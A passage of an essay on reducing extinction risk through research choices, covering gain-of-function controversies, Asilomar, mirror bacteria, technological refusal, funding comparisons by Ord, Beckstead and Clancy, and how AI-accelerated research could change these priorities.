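Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, doubt that anyone can reliably tell, years or decades ahead, which technologies that don't yet exist will be more dangerous. The NIH study suggests they may be right about basic research. The estimated effect of funding barely changed as Azoulay and colleagues allowed for more differences between research areas, and one explanation they offer is that the NIH can't tell in advance which areas will lead to the most inventions. If the NIH can't predict this with thousands of expert reviewers, it probably can't predict which research will be misused either.

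But some dangers are clear from the research proposal. A plan to find out whether a deadly virus could spread more easily is plainly dangerous, whereas nobody could have foreseen an atomic bomb from Hahn's experiments on uranium.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 the virologists Ron Fouchier, in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, in the United States, each revealed that he had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study influenza because the animals catch and spread it much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread between people. An American advisory board first asked journals to withhold the details and then, in 2012, agreed to publication. Meanwhile, influenza researchers voluntarily paused such work for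 about a year.

People often call this gain-of-function research, though the term also covers a lot of harmless biology. Its defenders argue that it protects people, because health officials who know which genetic changes let a virus spread between mammals can watch for those changes in birds and farm animals and decide which vaccines to prepare. Some experts had doubted that H5N1 could spread this way, and the experiments showed that it might. The defenders also argue that the same changes will eventually arise in nature, where there are no safety precautions.

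Critics reply that a list of mutations is of little use for prediction, because the same mutation can have different effects in another strain, and animal surveillance is too limited to detect mutations in time. They think safer experiments could answer most of the same questions. A virus could also escape from the laboratory, and someone could learn from a published result how to make a weapon.

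The two sides' estimates of the risk of escape differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby used records of laboratory infections to estimate that one laboratory working on such a virus for one year had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They expected between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier allowed for the precautions in his own laboratory, including vaccinated staff, and calculated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

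These estimates differ by a factor of at least three million. Fouchier's is hard to believe, because it is more than twice the age of the universe and a calculation like this covers only the failures that somebody thought to include. It might omit a badly maintained pipe, like the one behind the British foot-and-mouth leak. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures may still be much too high for the best laboratories, since they come from the average record across laboratories.

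If Ord is right that an escaped virus of this kind probably wouldn't kill everyone, the larger contribution to extinction risk comes from the knowledge, which remains available to anyone with better tools later. Vaccine research can have the same problem on a smaller scale when it requires people to learn how a virus evades immunity. Clean air and protective equipment don't have this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them.

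US policy on risky pathogen research has changed repeatedly. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in government laboratories, the government paused funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel to review individual proposals, but the panel examined only a handful in the following years. In May 2024 the White House published broader rules, due to take effect a year later. On 5 May 2025, the day before they took effect, President Trump signed an order that stopped federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of projects. The order gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 rules, and they missed the deadline in September 2025.

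A government can stop paying for a kind of research overnight, which is far easier than moving scientists to a new subject. It is harder to decide which research to stop. The American government has worked on defining this for more than a decade, with help from specialists who understand the experiments well but still disagree about whether the experiments protect people. A pause in government funding also does not stop work that is funded privately or in other countries.

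### Asilomar and mirror life

Scientists have sometimes paused research voluntarily. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. They advised against doing the riskiest ones. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976 and gradually relaxed them as the experiments proved much safer than people had feared.

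Asilomar, the standard example of scientific restraint, only briefly delayed a technology that nearly everyone present wanted to use. The participants concentrated on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme that would apply the new genetics to weapons, and a voluntary agreement among university scientists could do nothing to stop it.

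Such an agreement does not always hold at universities either. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies with edited genes until people had settled the questions of safety and public consent. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. Almost all other scientists in the field had held back, and a Chinese court sent him to prison, but if a technology could cause extinction, a single exception might be enough to cause it.

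In December 2024, 38 scientists went further than Berg's group had and asked colleagues never to make mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that the organisms would be safe. Many of the molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right glove, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems in people, animals and plants recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it. Viruses that attack ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through much of the living world. The group published its warning in the journal *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. It thought that nobody could build such a cell for at least a decade.

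Some members had worked towards mirror cells themselves. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her project after discussing the danger with others. The group continued to support research on single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. In 2025 scientists discussed the proposal at a meeting for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary and at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. Some of the remaining disagreement was about which research to restrict. Some chemists feared that restrictions would spread to useful molecules. Others wanted limits on larger components, such as a mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins, because a cell would be much easier to build once these existed.

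Mirror life is close to the best possible case for refusing a technology. A mirror cell has few uses that mirror molecules couldn't serve, no industry depends on it, and only a few laboratories had the skills to attempt it. The scientists who would have received credit for building one were among those who asked for the ban. They could also foresee the danger from known biology, long before anyone had to test it, which avoided the Collingridge dilemma. Very little of this is true of genetic engineering in general, which companies and hospitals use every day. Building a mirror cell will also become cheaper as biology improves, and the agreement will then have to cover many more people.

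### Whether refusal can last

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research stops. If he is right, refusal to develop a technology can't last forever. Someone who accepts this will see little point in refusing and will concentrate on getting protective technologies first.

Cremer and Kemp regard this as technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path whatever people decide, and they note that most scholars who study science and technology reject it. They see it in much of the research on existential risk. Some writers hold a subtler version, in which competition between states forces everyone to adopt any technology that gives a strong advantage. Others merely think control is too difficult to be worth trying. Cremer and Kemp object that all three views lead people to stop considering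 bans.

History gives Cremer and Kemp some support. Glass and steam engines served ceremonial purposes for centuries before anyone put them to practical use. In the early industrial revolution, water mills were more efficient and reliable than steam engines. Cremer and Kemp argue that factory owners chose steam because they could install it in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers. Politics and social conditions therefore affected which technology factories adopted.

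Their main example of refusal is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply routes. A 1976 convention prohibited hostile uses of such techniques, and this seems to have held back further research. But hostile uses were fairly easy to give up, since making rain had never seemed likely to win a war. The convention also allows peaceful uses, so governments kept much of the underlying capability, and several countries still seed clouds.

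No such example could refute the conjecture, because the conjecture has no deadline. A technology that people have refused for fifty or five hundred years might still arrive later. But even if the conjecture is true, a ban could be worthwhile because it could delay the technology. In the earlier example of arrival dates, even a short delay lowered the risk. If mirror life is certain to arrive in 2300, two and a half centuries without it would still be extremely valuable, particularly if people used some of that time to work out a defence.

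Cremer and Kemp also ask why it would be easier to speed up and slow down many connected technologies across the world than to ban the worst. This is a fair question about differential development as a government programme, but less of a problem for a charity that pays for masks and vaccines on its own. A ban also requires foresight, since somebody has to know what to prohibit.

The hardest problem for a lasting ban is enforcement. Cremer and Kemp fear that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance Bostrom recommended, and that the threat of extinction would give governments a perfect excuse to take and keep emergency powers. They point out that fear of nuclear war led the United States to give the President alone the power to launch a nuclear attack. They want the public to take part in deciding which risks to accept. Public support might make a ban last longer, but it wouldn't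 help inspectors find a secret laboratory. Refusal is therefore most promising where a technology offers little profit or military advantage and few people can build it, and least promising for cheap techniques that already have thousands of legitimate users.

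## What the argument implies for research priorities

A charity usually can't stop a dangerous technology, but it can choose which research to fund. To reduce extinction risk, it has to compare general support for science, work on particular dangers, and the many options in between. Ord told Wiblin that people make this choice harder by asking how much one person could change the risk. He thinks they should ask what mix of work would be best for a few thousand people to do, and then which part they could take on.

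### How far ahead anyone can see

In 2013, Beckstead listed better science among the promising broad approaches, but he later moved towards targeted work. He gave his reasons in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), while he was choosing grants for Open Philanthropy. One reason was that broad work is already popular, since every company that wants to succeed is in effect working for economic growth. He had also become more confident that people can foresee some of the dangers. For a while he suspected that better-informed people had an unspoken argument that AI mattered less than it seemed, but he never heard one.

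In his view, someone who thinks it is impossible to plan more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that don't yet exist should favour broad work. Someone who thinks people can anticipate and prepare for a few of the possibilities has more reason to choose targeted work.

Beckstead guessed that faster growth would, on balance, improve humanity's long-run prospects, partly because growing societies tend to be more peaceful and more open to social progress. He still preferred that the next grant go to targeted work. So a funder can reject Ord's worry about technology and still have much the same priorities.

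The main argument on the other side is the record of long-range forecasting. In *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, Christian Tarsney notes how hard it is to find accurate, non-trivial predictions that looked more than a century ahead. In the 1890s, shortly before relativity and quantum theory, the physicist Albert Michelson expected future progress in physics to come in the "sixth place of decimals". Beckstead, quoted on the EA Forum, gives the example of someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to make the best use of such a device. Drawing up telephone designs would achieve nothing, and this reader would do better to become a teacher or to defend science against its political and religious enemies.

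The telephone example supports general science well because the goal is an invention. More science would have helped much less if the goal had been to prevent the invention's misuse. Tomasik, whom EA Forum also quotes, thinks an altruist in 1800 could have guessed correctly that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would matter, a list that does not include science or technology.

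Targeted work today also requires much less foresight than either example suggests. Preparing for engineered pandemics means looking a few decades ahead, at techniques that biologists are already developing. Ord accepts that at most times in the past, nobody could have named the largest dangers. He hopes, however, that humanity will become far more careful within this century. If it does, most of the dangers nobody has yet imagined would arrive after people were ready for them. But his own estimates put the risk from unforeseen human causes as high as the risk from engineered pandemics.

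### Broad work other than science

Ord's preference for targeted work leaves room for reducing the risk factors he described, such as war between great powers.

Wiblin suggested to Beckstead a way to tell which broad work is safe to support. He said tools that make everyone more productive also help people who do harm, intentionally or not, while better moral values and better forecasting are much less likely to backfire. Better forecasting is safer because most countries would be glad if their rivals understood the consequences of their own actions. Beckstead agreed, and added wisdom and better-run bureaucracies to the list. His main example was the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. If governments and commentators had to make precise predictions that others could check, they might make better decisions about many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of.

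Ord also described where individual researchers could be useful. Few people in government have a background in natural science, so officials may lack scientific advice at a critical moment. Scientific bodies such as the Royal Society need people who think about ethics and future generations. Synthetic biology and AI, unlike nuclear weapons, are not secret, so people who worry about them can join these fields and work on making them safer. A biologist who designs ways to screen orders for dangerous DNA may do far more for humanity's survival than one who makes genetic engineering cheaper, although both need almost the same training.

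Institutions are harder to improve. British officials told Ord that they would love to spend more time on these risks but had to go back to whatever their minister needed by the following Wednesday. Governments rarely create major new international bodies, though they were eager to do so just after the Second World War. Ord wants people who understand existential risk to be in suitable positions when another such period comes. Planning how a new institution should operate costs very little compared with laboratory science, but the plans may go unused for decades.

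### What Ord asks of researchers

An appendix to *The Precipice* lists more than 50 projects in policy and research, and general support for science is not one of them. Ord wants companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA, and he wants to raise the budget of the Biological Weapons Convention from $1.4 million to $80 million. The scientific projects are mostly narrow studies of known dangers. He asks for better models of nuclear winter and for research on how to produce food if ordinary farming failed. He also wants ways to deflect large asteroids, perhaps only methods that nobody could use to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

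Several of these projects involve studying worst-case outcomes. In Times Higher Education's *Focus on existential threats, philosopher tells researchers* (2020), Ord said that only a fraction of the huge amount of research on climate change looks at the worst outcomes. He wanted to know whether warming could realistically reach 10 degrees, and whether it could cause the collapse of civilisation or even extinction. A 1% chance of such warming is a minor detail to a scientist interested in typical outcomes, but it may be most of the problem for anyone trying to prevent extinction.

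Academic careers discourage work on extinction risk. Ord said that papers on such large questions are harder to publish than papers on technical questions that thousands of people have already written about. He could work on them because the European Research Council and a philanthropist had paid for years of uninterrupted research. This suggests that a funder could get more work on extinction risk by offering long fellowships to people who already want to do it.

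Ord also asks scientists to accept some limits on what they publish. Nuclear physicists already know to be careful with ideas that could help more countries build weapons, and he told Times Higher Education that parts of bioengineering may need similar safeguards. He understood the case for openness, but denied that academic freedom gives scientists a right to publish whatever they like.

This request can conflict with the advice to study worst cases. A climate scientist can publish an estimate of the worst plausible warming without making it more likely, but a biologist who works out the worst plausible virus has taken a step towards making it. Clean air and masks again look like the safer place to start for pandemics.

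Ord's list of recommendations doesn't closely match his own risk estimates. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's policy & research recommendations* counts ten items on asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, and none on the category he calls "other" human causes. He puts the chance of a catastrophe from those other causes at one in 50, which is 200 times his figure for the three natural risks together. The post suggests that he may have wanted a list of concrete projects. Astronomers and geologists know what to study next, but nobody can yet propose equally precise research on such a vague danger.

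A later report, *Future proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), recommends that the UK government fund research on extreme risks and reform biosecurity, AI policy and risk management.

### The argument from neglect

The first thousand pounds spent on a neglected problem can pay for the most obviously useful work, which has probably already been done for a problem that receives billions. Suppose, as a rough rule, that each doubling of a field's funding brings the same benefit. The value of an extra pound is then inversely proportional to the field's current funding.

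Clancy estimates that the world spends about $357 billion a year on science, and Ord estimates that it spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Science spending is roughly 3,600 times larger, so under the rule, doubling all of science would have to reduce existential risk 3,600 times as much as doubling the protective work for an extra dollar to be equally well spent on either. For broad work as a whole, Ord puts the ratio in the tens of thousands, so the required multiple is even higher.

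By the same figures, if a general science grant were spread in proportion to existing spending, about 0.03% of it would go to reducing existential risk. A $10 million grant would provide less than $3,000 for this work.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider Ord's figure of $100 million far too low. If the true figure were $10 billion, the ratio would fall to about 36 and the protective share of the grant would rise to $280,000. General research can also accidentally protect people, as it did with nuclear winter, or endanger them, as it did with fission.

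A neglected project may still not be worthwhile. Beckstead's team at Open Philanthropy looked into growing meat from animal cells, a neglected project that could have done enormous good. Several of the scientists they consulted doubted that anyone could make the meat cheaply enough, so Open Philanthropy invested in a company that makes meat substitutes from plants. A neglected field may also be unable to use much money or many people. Beckstead said that effective altruists had no way to use large numbers of volunteers on their most valuable work, whereas Teach for America, which places graduates in American schools, has an obvious role for each recruit. The argument from neglect is strongest for the next few million dollars given to the field of existential risk. If a donor suddenly gave the field another billion, the thousandth researcher would probably add much less than the first few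 did.

### The case for funding science anyway

In 2019, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed a new field called progress studies to examine how progress happens and how to speed it up. People in this movement have several reasons to support science that don't depend on extinction risk. The most obvious is that science makes people healthier and richer. Clancy estimates that these benefits are worth far more than the science costs.

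Some of this work may help both present and future people. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's lecture summary, *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, lists better education, greater prosperity and more effective political institutions as examples, all of which could make society more resilient.

Jason Crawford supports particular safety measures, such as better laboratory biosecurity, and wants scientists and engineers to learn about their moral responsibility for what they create. He objects when people go from thinking a technology is dangerous to being reluctant to speed up progress in general. He also thinks people know much more about raising economic growth by a percentage point or two than about preventing an AI catastrophe. They have history, data and economic theory to guide them, and if a growth policy fails, they can try another.

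One reply to Crawford was that nobody can experiment on the growth of the whole world either. AI safety researchers can at least test their methods on existing systems, often within hours or weeks. This reply is convincing for AI, but nobody can run a safe trial of a pandemic that might end humanity. So Crawford may be right that growth policy has better evidence behind it. But this helps the funder only if growth reduces extinction risk, and the historical data he has in mind can't show whether it does.

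In *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argues for making sustainable economic growth as fast as possible. Beckstead told Wiblin that he agreed with much of the book but expected progress to follow an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. If so, faster growth would bring people to an excellent state sooner without making that state any better, and whether they get there at all matters far more than how soon. He said that he and Cowen would almost agree if "sustainable" included not destroying ourselves. He suspected that they really disagreed about foresight, and that Cowen doubted anyone could usefully prepare for specific dangers and preferred to build institutions that work well in general.

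The response to COVID-19 shows the value of general scientific capability. In April 2020 Cowen, Collison and the biologist Patrick Hsu started Fast Grants, which promised scientists a decision on funding for COVID-19 research within 48 hours. The scientists could use the money quickly because decades of general funding had already paid for their laboratories and skills. Without that base, a fast grant would have achieved little. But in April 2020 scientists had the base and lacked quick money to work on a particular danger. A funder preparing for the next pandemic could conclude that broad capability is essential but that the next dollar may still be better spent on something specific.

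### A funder that does both

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has supported both general science and work on catastrophic risk. To choose among the risks, Beckstead asked how likely each was to derail civilisation, how much attention it already received and how much anyone could do about it. AI and biosecurity ranked highest. In 2017 he believed that no other philanthropic foundation gave more to either than Open Philanthropy did.

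In these two fields the staff consider the danger of each piece of research. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that they might support one project and decline another because of what its results could be used for. His programme, Innovation Policy, worked on science as a whole, where it is impossible to choose between projects in this way. For instance, a change in immigration law that lets in more scientists would admit those who study vaccines and those who study dangerous viruses on the same terms. The organisation expanded this broad work in March 2025, when it announced a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress.

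Clancy used invented figures to explain why such work can be attractive. Suppose spending $1 billion a year on better scientific institutions made all science 10% more productive. This would be like adding $36 billion to the world's annual science budget. If each dollar spent on science produces $70 of social value, the benefit would be about $2.5 trillion a year, or 2,500 times the cost.

The result is different for a funder who cares only about existential risk. If protective work is 0.03% of science, improving all of science by 10% is worth about $10 million of extra protective work. Spending the $1 billion directly on protection would buy a hundred times as much, even before counting the dangerous research that the improvement would also speed up. The two options would be equal only if protective work made up about 2.8% of science, roughly a hundred times Ord's estimate.

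An organisation with both aims therefore has good reason to keep two budgets and judge each by its own standard. Clancy said that if his study had reached an unfavourable conclusion about science, Open Philanthropy would not have tried to obstruct research, but might have moved the money to an unrelated cause, such as farm animal welfare, or to helping society choose more wisely which science to pursue.

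He doubts that choosing wisely can replace general support, because nobody can foresee most uses of a discovery. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought nobody could separate useful technologies from dangerous ones more than five or ten years ahead. For example, hardly anyone who bought a video game in the 1990s was trying to advance AI, but demand for better games led companies to develop chips that do many calculations at once. Those chips, together with the enormous amounts of text that other people put online, made large language models possible.

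### If AI does the research

All these comparisons assume that research continues at roughly its present pace. William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse think AI could soon produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that this would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Even in their cautious scenario, AI research effort would grow fivefold each year once it matched the human total. That is well above the required rate, which leaves plenty of room for delays from experiments that can't be sped up.

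They expected the fastest progress in fields that need little equipment, such as mathematics and computer science. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, and many of its most striking results had come in those two fields. These results are weaker evidence that AI will speed up medicine, where a new vaccine, however good, still has to go through trials in people. Someone who makes a weapon can skip such trials, so faster research might favour attack over defence at first.

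To show what faster progress would feel like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. They expect such an acceleration to considerably raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe, but they don't claim it would be worse overall than slower progress.

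The effect of faster research depends partly on how many dangers institutions can handle at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous technology appears every ten years, and that each needs three years of research to produce a countermeasure and two more for governments to introduce it. Ten such technologies would expose people to a total of 50 years of danger, counting each technology separately. If research becomes ten times as fast, a technology arrives every year and each countermeasure takes about four months to invent, but governments still need two years to introduce it. The total falls to 23 years if governments can work on all ten at the same time, but rises to 68 if they can work on only one at a time, because later countermeasures have to wait.

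Faster research could therefore increase or reduce the total danger, and extra money for science would not reduce the number of dangers still to come. Ordinary scientific grants would also matter less if research were soon to run ten times as fast, because a year of progress gained today would then bring later discoveries forward by only about five weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand, which has little point if AI will soon do it far better.

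Protective research that AI could do later is also less urgent than work that AI can't speed up or that people will need before AI can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest stockpiling protective equipment, installing lamps that kill germs in indoor air, and building systems to detect new diseases. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn enough to make good decisions. Many civil servants who work on sensitive subjects couldn't easily use the best AI systems when their essay came out, so governments could also start changing their rules.

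Another proposal is for researchers to make AI useful for protection sooner, by collecting the data an AI system would need to work on a particular danger and preparing well-defined questions for it to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that gaining even a few months might be enormously valuable in such a fast-moving period, because the help might then arrive before the danger. They would also prioritize AI that makes forecasts, checks arguments and advises governments. Ord and Beckstead prefer these kinds of broad work, though here AI would do some of it.

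They also consider changing the pace of AI development. Governments could slow it by requiring tests before companies release new systems, though this would probably need an international agreement, since countries that ignored the rules would otherwise gain an advantage. Their more surprising suggestion is to begin the acceleration sooner. If companies improved their methods now, AI would have fewer easy improvements left to find later, and progress at its fastest might be easier to manage. But this would leave less time to learn how to control such systems.
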